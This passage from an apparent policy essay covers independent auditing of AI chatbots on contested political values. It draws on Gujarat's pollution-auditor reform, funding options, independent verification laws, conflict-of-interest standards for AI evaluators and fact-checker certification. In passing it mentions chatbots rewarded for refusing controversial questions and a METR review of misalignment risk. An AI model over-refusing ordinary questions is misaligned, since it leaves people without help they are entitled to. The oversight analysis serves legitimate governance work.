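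Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The likely reason is that the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far over the limit, so the rest had little to fear from an honest report. An AI developer would likewise have little reason to respond to a truthful audit that no buyer, regulator or journalist acted on.

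Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much each part of the package contributed, because every factory under the new system got every part. They have some evidence on the accuracy bonus, since auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as it began, but something else could have changed at the same time. They also think the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or hand some of it back to the factory. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements, an assigned auditor might skip them.

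gulzar05 (2015), a blogger, complains that the researchers compared their reform with an unusually bad system, and that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small engineering works such as school buildings. It is a fair point about the size of the effect. Nobody should expect an 80% fall in false reports where most auditors are already honest. But the bad system had an ordinary design, in which the company under audit chose the auditor and paid the bill.

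### What became of the reform

Gujarat's regulator approved the changes in 2012 but needed the court's permission and could not introduce them until January 2015. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the regulator adopted random assignment and fixed fees. The regulator had also approved back-checks by academics, but by 2019 officials were still only reading through the auditors' reports. None of them explained why, but 3ie suggests that the regulator may have lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors may have resisted. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but continued to let factories certify themselves.

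In August 2025 India's national government issued rules under which registered environmental auditors are also assigned at random. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis by two law students in Law and Other Things, notes two weaknesses: a government officer's findings override an auditor's when they conflict, and nobody has to publish the audit reports.

The Gujarat regulator kept the cheap parts of the package and postponed the back-checks, which would have exposed bad auditing. Anyone who sets up a similar scheme for AI should therefore pay for the back-checks before the first audit begins.

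### What a second team can check

Back-checkers in Gujarat could return to a chimney and take a reading that didn't depend on anybody's opinion. No instrument can measure whether a chatbot's answer about abortion was fair, but a second team can check the many factual statements an auditor of contested values makes about what it did.

Transcripts are the easiest to check. The second team sends some of the same prompts to the same version of the chatbot. Because chatbots vary their answers, the team should compare rates rather than individual replies. If the auditor reported refusals to 5% of requests and the second team gets refusals to 30% of a large random sample, the auditor should explain the difference. The retest has to happen quickly, as it did in Gujarat, because developers update and retire their models.

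The second team can also compare the auditor's raw records with the published results and with the list of prompts fixed beforehand. Suppose an auditor has altered the scores of 20 answers out of 1,000, and the second team checks a random 20% of the answers. The team has an 80% chance of missing each altered score, so its chance of missing all 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If the auditor altered only five, that chance is 33%. A 20% sample is therefore good at detecting many altered scores but not a few well-chosen ones, so the second team should check every answer in any group that decides the verdict.

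Some scoring rules leave no room for judgement. If the rule is that an answer fails when it declines to write the essay a user requested, the second team can check whether the auditor applied it. The team can't do this for a rule that an answer must be "respectful", but it can test whether scorers apply such a rule consistently by repeating some answers without telling them. If 50 answers appear twice and scorers change their mark on five, that is ordinary inconsistency. The team then adds 50 pairs of answers that are identical except that the politicians' parties are swapped. If scorers give different marks to 20 of these pairs, and the Republican version gets the lower mark in 18, the party is probably affecting their marks. The team needs to choose the pairs carefully, since swapping the parties can make a true sentence false.

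A second team with opposing politics can rescore a sample of the answers without seeing the original scores. If the auditor's scorers pass 80% and the second team passes 65%, the gap doesn't prove that either was dishonest, because they may hold different values. Both teams should therefore score a practice set before the audit. If they differed by 15 points there too, the auditor can publish both figures as an honest disagreement. If they differed by only three points, somebody should find out why the gap grew.

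The accuracy bonus is the hardest part to copy. Paying scorers to match the opposing team's scores would reward them for guessing their opponents' opinions, and paying them for consistency alone would reward anyone who gave every answer the same mark. It would be safer to pay bonuses only for checks with a factual answer, such as whether transcripts are accurate and samples are complete.

Random assignment also needs changes to work for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all measuring the same pollutants. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on assessing the safety of the most advanced AI, mostly at a handful of organisations, and far fewer test how AI answers political questions. If a developer's auditor were drawn at random from three that defined fairness differently, the developer couldn't choose the most convenient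 one, but the verdict would depend on luck. All the auditors would need to use the same evaluation suite, or each developer would need two auditors drawn from opposing camps.

### Who could pay instead of the developer

Philanthropists and developers now provide most of the money for AI assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several alternatives, each of which would free auditors from one kind of pressure but expose them to another. It doesn't recommend any of them, because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

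Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a pooled industry fund. Leading developers would each contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. Large American companies pay their financial auditors similar amounts. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the auditors, and rotate them after a set period. The nonprofit would take advice from the industry and from civil society.

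No developer could then dismiss an auditor over a bad result. But all developers benefit from an easy test, so together they could press the fund to set lenient rules on who can audit or which methods auditors can use. Unless the law required developers to contribute, any large one could also threaten to leave the fund.

A compulsory levy would remove that threat. A regulator would collect the money and assign the auditors, much as the board that the US Senate backed in 2010 would have assigned credit raters. Pressure would then come from whoever controls the regulator. A president who disliked an auditor's findings about an AI's answers on immigration could appoint officials to drop the auditor from the list. It would help to fix the levy's rate in law, give members of the regulator's board long, staggered terms, and prevent any political party from holding a majority on it.

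Direct public funding makes auditors even more dependent on politicians, who can cut an institute's budget without changing any law. Its advantage is scale. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, while METR has 21 to 50 employees. An institute the size of Britain's could afford large panels of scorers from every camp.

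Insurers look attractive as assessors because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that governments should require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments. A separate article from the institute gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, so a company that insures the whole street gains more from the work than the homeowner does and has a stronger reason to encourage it.

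This could take a long time even for ordinary AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, yet insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' precautions.

A more basic problem is that insurers price losses, and disputes over values seldom cause any. A chatbot that gives only one side's arguments about abortion may anger millions of people without causing an insurance claim. But a false accusation against a politician could lead to a libel suit, and a customer might sue if a slanted chatbot broke the terms of a contract. Insurers might pay for audits of those risks, but they would mainly want to avoid lawsuits, so an auditor who depended on them would be tempted to reward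 chatbots for refusing any controversial question.

Customers have more reason to care about slant, because their own users will complain about it. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who founded the auditing nonprofit AVERI, thinks large businesses may start to demand audits of the models they buy, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). But customers can also pressure an auditor. A Catholic hospital group and an abortion rights charity would want different answers from a chatbot, and each could hire an auditor who shared its views. As with credit ratings, most customers will also wait for somebody else to pay for the audits.

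AVERI itself depends on philanthropy. Fortune reports that its donors include Halcyon Futures, Coefficient Giving, Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former employees of leading AI companies, but no current executives of those companies. Some donors have stakes in AI companies, and an auditor who wants a grant renewed can often guess, without being told, which findings would please a donor. Donors also choose which questions auditors study. If a progressive foundation pays for an audit of answers about police violence and no conservative foundation pays for one about religious liberty, the public will hear about only one kind of slant, even if the audit is flawless. Having donors from opposing sides reduces this problem, as long as the auditor could survive losing any one of them.

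For contested values, a compulsory levy seems the best of these arrangements, but only if neither the developers nor the party in power can control how auditors are assigned. If a country can't create a board that both parties trust, several auditors with different funders would be safer, even though each would be open to some pressure.

### Licensing private verifiers

Some reformers would let private organisations do much of the regulating. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this a regulatory market. The government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators, and every AI developer has to buy oversight from one of them. According to the Institute for Law and AI's summary, supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and that laws can't keep up with the technology. They expect private regulators to know more, and competition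 to push them to improve their methods.

Fathom, an American nonprofit, turned a similar idea from the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation. It calls the licensed bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Under the scheme in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, developers who volunteer for verification receive a trusted seal and a clearer legal position. Fathom's early proposals offered a larger reward, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes Fathom's campaign for state laws that would give companies some legal immunity if they could show that they met safety standards.

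California passed the best-known of these bills, SB 813, in 2026. Fathom sponsored it and technology trade associations opposed it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September, along with a second bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how much the bill changed. An early version made certification a defence against lawsuits over harm caused by AI, and a later one had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit but doesn't have to accept it as proof of anything. No company has to hire an IVO. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs.

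Connecticut also passed a law in 2026 that sets up a multi-year pilot, in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates will help a company in court without fully protecting it. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of the idea, with a report due by 1 November 2026. In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. It would go further than the states by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, but Congress has not passed it.

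All of these measures are about safety, and the model would be harder to apply to contested values. A government can decide that chatbots mustn't help anyone make a pathogen and leave experts to work out how to test for that. If it decides that chatbots must be fair about abortion, it has to either take a side by defining "fair" itself or let developers choose the IVO whose definition suits them.

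### When the market rewards leniency

The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own IVOs. California's law forbids an IVO to accept payment that depends on its findings, but lets the assessed company pay it at market rates. A developer therefore can't offer a bonus for a good result, but it can hire a different IVO the next year if it dislikes the findings. Fathom considers a rival proposal from OpenAI the weakest version of the idea because developers would also hire their own auditors under it.

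Supporters reply that competition will raise standards. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* predicts a "race to the top" as IVOs compete to provide better assurance. This could happen if the people who rely on a seal can tell a strict IVO from a lenient one, because developers gain little from a seal that nobody believes. A large company buying a chatbot might hire experts who can tell the difference, but most voters can't tell, and many would judge an IVO by whether they liked its verdict.

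Supporters also argue that supervision matters more than who pays. Verra, which sets standards for carbon offsets, made this argument about its own auditors in *Beyond the Headlines*, which points out that the party seeking a certificate pays for the audit in almost every regulated industry and asks, "Who else would?" Verra's critics answered in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor* that in every case they had examined, auditors had signed off. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) calls for an independent body to assign carbon auditors instead.

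Verra is right that supervision matters, since Gujarat's reform included back-checks as well as a new way of paying auditors. But Gujarat's old system had safeguards much like those in the new IVO laws: licences, limits on repeat business and the power to strike off dishonest auditors. They did little good when the regulator rarely checked auditors' work, and auditors filed false reports on a large scale.

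As with credit ratings, leniency pays when the extra fees outweigh the risk of exposure. Suppose a lenient IVO attracts k more clients than a strict one, each paying a fee F. Let c be the chance that the government catches it and V the value of the licence it would then lose. Leniency is profitable if:

k × F > c × V

If leniency brings in two extra clients at $1 million each and the licence is worth $10 million, the government has to catch more than 20% of lenient IVOs to make leniency unprofitable. If the government assigns the clients, leniency brings in no extra fees, so even a small chance of being caught is a deterrent. An IVO could still take a bribe or save money by doing less work, which is why Gujarat's reformers wanted back-checks as well as random assignment.

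How the government pays IVOs also matters. In 2023 Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled a regulatory market in which AI companies and private regulators gradually adopt whichever strategies earn them the most. They warned against paying regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour. Companies would learn to behave well while regulators were watching closely, so the regulators would earn nothing and stop investing in better tests. The researchers recommended paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

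On contested values, a bounty would also encourage auditors to report too much bias, because they would be paid for each case they found. Regular payment with a penalty for failures is better, but it works only if the government can recognise a failure. The government could withhold payment from an IVO that invented transcripts or ignored its own scoring rules, but not from one that had merely chosen a lenient definition of fairness.

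## Checking auditors for financial, personal and political ties

Penalties apply only after something has gone wrong. Before the work starts, whoever commissions an audit (the commissioner) can check whether the auditor has ties to anyone with an interest in the result. If there is a tie, the commissioner can disclose it and leave readers to judge it, recuse the person with the tie from decisions it could affect, or exclude that person or the whole organisation from the audit.

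Requiring auditors to disclose their ties is the easiest remedy, but also the weakest. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more if the guess was too high exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure is therefore best kept for ties that are too weak or too common to forbid.

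### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The best-known rules of this kind for AI come from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose open letter on embedded evaluators set conditions on ownership and pay. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says METR staff contributed to it, and METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among its first adopters. Evaluators therefore wrote the rules they now apply to themselves, as accountants did for a long time.

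Much of AEF-1 concerns working conditions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the minimum conditions evaluators need as open-ended access to query the system, enough computing power and time for exploratory testing, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

According to the passages in Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), section 2.2 of AEF-1 forbids the developer to exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. The specific prompts in section 2.4 cover staff who currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, and equity stakes held by competitors. For ties other than developer control, AEF-1 mostly relies on disclosure.

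Joe Bak-Coleman, a social scientist, first criticised the Forum in November 2026 for its members' shared donors and staff. Some of the people involved replied by pointing to AEF-1. In a December post, Bak-Coleman complained that AEF-1 ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest. About a third of AEF-1's 39 references are to its authors' own work.

### Past and future jobs

The checklist's question about employment covers only people who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a competitor. An evaluator who left the company last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal PNAS, which counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

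Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic before its stock market listing was discussing a job with Anthropic.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, and whom OpenAI credits as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- An economist who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

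Bak-Coleman is right about the wording of the question, but some of the examples are more serious than others. METR had announced the economist's arrival from OpenAI in its progress report, though someone reading only the risk assessment would not have learned of it. Former employees can also be useful because they know a company's weak points. The University of Waterloo's *Conflict of Interest (COI) Guidelines for Applications Undergoing Merit or Ethical Review* similarly note that research reviewers with conflicts sometimes have valuable expertise.

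The job talks are more serious. METR disclosed them in its own report, which Bak-Coleman cites, and so went further than the checklist's question about employment. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts arguably covers job talks too. But disclosure doesn't remove an auditor's incentive to please a company they hope to work for. Under a stricter rule for American accountants, an audit team member who is considering a job with the client must tell their firm and leave the audit.

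The tie matters more because readers couldn't check most of the evidence and had to rely on the evaluators' judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns against building safety standards on opaque judgement.

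### Competitors' stakes

Section 2.2 doesn't stop a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Under its wording, OpenAI could control the organisation that assesses Anthropic, though the evaluator would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, an interpretability company that OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so the case shows a gap in the rule but no harm from it. American heart specialists have closed the same gap in their guidelines by treating a panellist's tie to the maker of a competing drug as relevant. That panellist can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

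Audits of political bias need this rule even more than safety audits do, because they usually rank chatbots. An investor in one developer gains if a rival's chatbot is ranked the most slanted.

### Family, friends and small payments

Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister before assessing it, and argues that no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch this. Other institutions differ on which relatives' interests they count. Mayo Clinic counts those of a researcher's spouse or domestic partner and dependent children. The Hastings Center's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2026) adds parents and siblings, including those of the spouse, so it would cover the sister's shares.

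Friendships are harder to regulate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges objects that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted. The comparison is fair, but the field is so small that a ban on friendships might leave few qualified safety evaluators. Auditors of political answers have less excuse for such ties, since survey researchers who know nobody at an AI company can do most of the work.

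Institutions also disagree about how much money matters. UKRI's *Declaration of interests guidance for assessors, reviewers and panellists*, from Britain's main public research funder, counts it as a conflict if an applicant's organisation pays the assessor more than £5,000 a year. Mayo Clinic asks researchers to disclose any shares or consulting income, whatever the amount. An AI auditor can easily meet Mayo's rule because there are so few developers to ask about.

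### Access as leverage

A developer can also influence an auditor by controlling the access that the next audit will need. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings, even if nobody censors them. Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that projects that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access behind them were at most partly independent.

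Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 can't deal with this problem, and a standard for single evaluations probably can't. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the parties agree on access rights before a review begins. This would make it harder for a developer to restrict access halfway through, but the developer could still decline to invite the evaluator back.

Under Anthropic's own test of independence, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Read strictly, the condition about operational dependence would disqualify almost anyone who needs inside access. METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, relied on information from Anthropic and ten business days of special access to the model (METR, 2026).

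Auditors who depend on a company can still criticize it. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, although Anthropic could have vetoed the review. This is good evidence that Anthropic didn't control their conclusions outright, but one critical review can't show how often evaluators soften their language to keep their access.

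An auditor of contested values can mostly avoid depending on developers for access by paying for ordinary accounts. Some dependence remains, because a developer can close a critic's accounts or enforce its terms of service against them. The commissioner should therefore get a written promise from each developer not to do either, and should refuse free credits.

### METR's own policy

METR has published more about its conflicts than the checklist requires. On its About page, it promises to mitigate conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. According to Bak-Coleman, METR's policy is for staff to write down every potential conflict in full and ask whether an unaffiliated, reasonable person who read the list would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This test covers ties that no checklist includes, such as job talks and donors' investments. Its weakness is that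 METR's own staff have to judge how that person would react.

METR does this work for Anthropic without a fee, at least in the case of Mythos 5.1, and is funded by donations. METR's *Why donate?* page rules out gifts made by or at the direction of employees of the leading AI companies. METR's founder, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, described a looser rule that allowed gifts from individual employees, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. In the same post, the founder acknowledged that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Someone vetting METR should ask when each rule applied and whether METR still holds money it accepted under the looser one.

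### The argument over philanthropic money

According to Bak-Coleman's November post, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. The head of Guidelight, a Forum member, had previously advised OpenAI and directed an AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators depended on grants from a charity funded by oil money. The December post adds that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

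Defenders of philanthropy first point to the lack of alternatives. Koivula and Tlaie say it has filled a gap that no other suitable source of money has, though they find it unpredictable and too small. METR wanted about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026, and few funders other than governments, developers and wealthy donors could provide that. Some evaluators mix their funding. According to Epoch AI's *Support us* page, most of its money comes from grants and donations, but it also has contracts with companies such as Google and with government agencies. Adan and colleagues say an evaluator controls grant money for as long as the grant lasts, because a developer can't withdraw it, but only partly controls a company's free credits.

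Both sides have a point, because a grant replaces dependence on the developer with dependence on the donor. Giving shares in a developer to charity doesn't fully solve this problem, though Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have done so. Suppose the foundation funding an auditor has $1 billion, 40% of it in one developer's shares. If an unfavorable audit cut the share price by 25%, the foundation would lose $100 million and have less money for the auditor's next grant.

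The oil comparison is inexact because many of these donors believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. They may prefer alarming findings, even if they own shares that would gain from reassuring ones. It is therefore hard to predict which way their funding might bias the findings, but that won't much reassure someone who distrusts both motives.

A Cochrane review updated in 2017 by Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers comparing drug and medical device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely than other studies to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Yet they did about as well on standard checks of quality, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment). The sponsored products may sometimes be better. Other likely explanations are that companies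 compare their drug with a weak alternative or leave bad results unpublished.

A convenient choice of topics could skew a political audit in the same way, even if the auditor scored the answers carefully. But the review concerned manufacturers, so we can't use it to estimate how large the effect is when a foundation provides the money.

### Political commitments

Rules on conflicts of interest mostly cover money, jobs and family. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025), for example, defines a conflict broadly enough to include "other personal considerations", but requires staff to avoid or mitigate only financial conflicts. That focus makes sense for a trial of a heart drug, but it leaves out the most obvious worry about an audit of AI answers on abortion, which is that the auditors have political ties to one side.

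Some evidence suggests that researchers' views affect their results. In one large experiment, dozens of research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. In *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, George Borjas and Nate Breznau compared the results of 71 of these teams by their members' views on immigration. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects on public support than teams that opposed it, largely because they built their statistical models differently. In an earlier analysis of the experiment, researchers' beliefs explained little of the overall variation in results. Views therefore seem to shift the average result without determining what any one team finds, and they do so through modelling choices that an auditor can fix in advance.

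Political donations are the easiest ties to check. American authorities publish the names of people who give a federal candidate more than $200 in an election cycle, so critics can find these gifts whether or not the auditor discloses them. But someone who gave a senator $250 isn't necessarily more partisan than a colleague who gave nothing but often argues about politics. In professions where most donors support the same party, a ban on donors would also exclude more of that party's supporters than the other's. It seems reasonable to ask only senior staff about their donations, and only about those that are already public.

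Asking about opinions is much riskier. Washington, D.C., bans discrimination by political affiliation, and British law protects some philosophical beliefs. European data law treats political opinions as sensitive information. In 1996 the US Supreme Court gave government contractors some of the protection against political retaliation that public employees have. A question about abortion can also screen people by religion, because many people oppose it on religious grounds. Somebody also has to decide which opinions are too extreme. A Republican administration might find most applicants from universities too progressive to be fair, and a Democratic one might find most applicants from churches too conservative.

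A politically balanced team avoids some of this, since nobody has to be rejected for having a view, but random selection won't reliably produce one. If 20% of qualified applicants are conservative, a randomly chosen team of six has a 26% chance of including no conservatives (0.8⁶). Balance also doesn't help much if the director makes all the difficult decisions, or if the team's Democrats and Republicans share the outlook of people who work in technology. The commissioner can run a voluntary, anonymous survey of the staff's politics and publish only the totals.

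An auditor's political commitment also matters more in some jobs than in others. If an audit scores answers about abortion separately by camp, it needs committed opponents of abortion and committed supporters of abortion rights as scorers, and an activist can do that job well. The same activist shouldn't choose the final wording of the questions or settle disputes between scorers. A rule about roles is easier to enforce fairly than a judgement about who is open-minded, though Forum AI is right that metrics are only as good as the people who apply them.

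### The questions to ask

The commissioner can ask the organisation and everyone who works on the audit the same questions. The four-year period in the table follows PNAS. The one-year wait follows American law on financial audits, which makes an accounting firm wait a year before auditing a company whose new finance chief came from the firm's audit team. The other limits are judgement calls.

| Tie | What to ask | Period | Remedy |
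|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Has any AI developer paid you for other work? | Past four years | Disclose past payments. Exclude an organisation with significant current business or pay that depends on the findings |
| Equity | Do you hold shares, options or promised equity in any developer? Does any developer own part of you? | Now, until a year after publication | Staff sell or recuse themselves. Exclude an organisation that any developer controls |
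| Past jobs | Have you worked or consulted for a developer? | Past four years | Recuse for two years from judging that company or its rivals, then disclose |
| Future jobs | Have you applied to a developer, or discussed a job with one? | From the start until a year after publication | Recuse at the first conversation |
| Family and friends | Does a partner, child, parent, sibling or housemate work for a developer or own its shares? Do you have close friends there? | Now | Recuse for a partner or housemate. Disclose the others |
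| Donors | Who provides more than 5% of your income, and what AI shares and political causes do they support? | Past four years, and promised grants | Disclose. Exclude if a donor can influence the findings |
| Access | Could a developer cut off anything that this audit or the next one needs? | Until the next planned audit | Buy ordinary access, and disclose any dependence that remains |
| Politics | Have you held a post in a party, campaign or group that takes sides on the topics tested? Have you made large donations? | Past four years | Disclose, and recuse from neutral roles. Never exclude for opinions alone |

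The commissioner should also check the answers. Bak-Coleman found many of the ties by reading staff biographies, investment announcements and published reports, which takes only hours.

### Vetting an imaginary auditor

Suppose a public university wants to know how chatbots from two developers, Alder and Birch, answer questions about abortion, guns and immigration. Fairlead, an imaginary nonprofit with ten staff and a $3 million budget, offers to do the audit.

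One foundation provides $1.8 million of the budget, or 60%. Half of its endowment is in Birch shares, and its president sits on Fairlead's board. The university can accept the grant if Fairlead discloses it, but the president has to leave the board before the work begins, because the board can dismiss the director. A progressive foundation gives another $500,000, which Fairlead discloses, and the university pays a conservative research group to back-check a sample of the answers.

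Fairlead's lead analyst left Alder 14 months ago and still owns some of its shares. Even after selling them, the analyst couldn't score answers from either company because the job was too recent, but can explain to colleagues how Alder's standing instructions work. One scorer had a first interview with Birch last week and leaves the audit. The statistician, whose brother sells software for Birch, discloses this and stays, and somebody else reruns the calculations. Fairlead also returns $50,000 in free credits from Alder and buys ordinary accounts.

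The political answers take longer to deal with. Seven staff describe themselves as left-leaning, one as right-leaning and two as neither, so Fairlead recruits three more right-leaning scorers. One scorer volunteers for a group that campaigns against abortion, and can stay as a declared member of the anti-abortion panel. The director worked on a Democratic Senate campaign two years ago, so can manage the budget and the schedule but can't settle disputes about wording or scores. Two outsiders, one chosen by each camp, settle those disputes together.

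Finally, the university applies METR's test with real readers instead of an imagined one. It shows the whole list of ties and remedies to 20 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people and asks whether they would trust the audit materially less. Three of the left-leaning readers and 12 of the right-leaning readers say yes, and most of those 12 give the director's campaign job as the reason. The university asks Fairlead to appoint a different director for this audit. If Fairlead refuses, or if the foundation's president insists on keeping the board seat, the university looks for another auditor.

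## Certifying auditors: lessons from fact-checking

The university vetted Fairlead for a single audit, and the next customer would have to repeat most of the work. A certifier could vet auditors once for all customers by checking them against published rules and giving a badge to those that comply. Fact-checkers have had a certifier like this for about ten years. They can rely on a ground truth far more often than auditors of contested values can, yet critics on both the left and the right have accused their certifier of approving the wrong fact-checkers.

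### How the fact-checking network works

The International Fact-Checking Network began in late 2015 as a unit of the Poynter Institute, a nonprofit journalism school in Florida. According to Orsek and Ozsoy (2020), in *IFCN’s Code of Principles Transparency Report for 2020*, 35 organisations from 27 countries signed its code of principles as soon as it appeared in 2016. That December, Facebook (now Meta) announced that it would have outside fact-checkers rate posts and would use the code to choose them. The network began vetting applicants after this announcement, according to a note attached to the original code (International Fact-Checking Network, 2016).

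The International Fact-Checking Network's current code, *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, has five principles, which cover non-partisanship, sources, funding, methods and corrections. The network divides these into 31 criteria for its assessors to apply. Certified organisations, called signatories, must judge claims by the same standard, whoever made them, and choose claims mainly for their reach and importance. They must not "unduly concentrate" on one side or take positions on policy. Independent organisations must list every source that provides at least 5% of their revenue. An organisation can't join if a state or party controls its editorial work.

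*Application process for the IFCN code of principles*, an older description from the International Fact-Checking Network, explains how fact-checkers apply to become signatories. The applicant pays $200, and the network pays an outside assessor $350 to check the application. Assessors are usually journalism professors, researchers or media consultants who know the applicant's country. They can ask for changes before recommending approval or rejection, and an advisory board then votes. A rejected applicant can appeal, or pay again and get a different assessor. Signatories originally had to renew every year, but those with five successful renewals now renew every two years, according to *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds*.

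The network chooses and pays the assessor, so an applicant can't shop for a lenient one the way a developer can under the auditee-pays model. The board is a weaker safeguard. According to the International Fact-Checking Network's *Advisory Board*, members from signatory organisations vote on applications, while independent members don't. Fact-checkers know the work well, but they are judging colleagues and competitors, and their own organisations will come up for renewal. Poynter acquired PolitiFact, a signatory, in 2018. A transparency statement from the network lists Facebook, Google, the US State Department and the Open Society Foundations among its funders since 2015.

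Facebook's programme made the badge much more valuable by requiring fact-checkers to sign the professional code before they could take part. Signatories could now earn money from Facebook, and their ratings could hurt other publishers, because Facebook showed posts rated false to fewer people. The disputes that followed were as much about this power over competitors as about the code.

### The Weekly Standard and ThinkProgress

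The Weekly Standard, a conservative magazine, applied for certification in 2017. The Daily Beast's *How The Weekly Standard Played Facebook and Screwed ThinkProgress* reports that Facebook had already told the network's director, Alexios Mantzarlis, that it wanted the magazine as a partner. Mantzarlis said he told Facebook this would not affect the decision.

The assessor, Coddington, found in *TWS Fact Check* that almost all the claims the magazine checked in May and June 2017 were either false liberal claims or true conservative claims. The selection was fairly even-handed after a relaunch in November, but the new version was only three weeks old, and the network normally wanted a three-month record. Coddington recommended approval with changes. The network's staff counted the three months from the original launch rather than the relaunch, and the magazine got its badge.

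In September 2018 the progressive site ThinkProgress published an article about Brett Kavanaugh, then a Supreme Court nominee. Kavanaugh had endorsed a legal test at his confirmation hearing, a year after saying it was inconsistent with Roe v. Wade, the ruling that then protected abortion rights. ThinkProgress argued that the two statements together showed he opposed Roe, but its headline claimed that he "said he would kill Roe v. Wade". The Weekly Standard rated the article false because Kavanaugh had never said that.

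ThinkProgress replied in *Facebook's idea of 'fact-checking'* that "said" can mean "indicated" and that the Weekly Standard hadn't addressed the legal argument. It also complained that none of Facebook's five American fact-checking partners leaned left. It quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, as writing that posts rated false lose 80% of their future traffic. When ThinkProgress complained to Facebook, an employee told it to ask the magazine for a correction.

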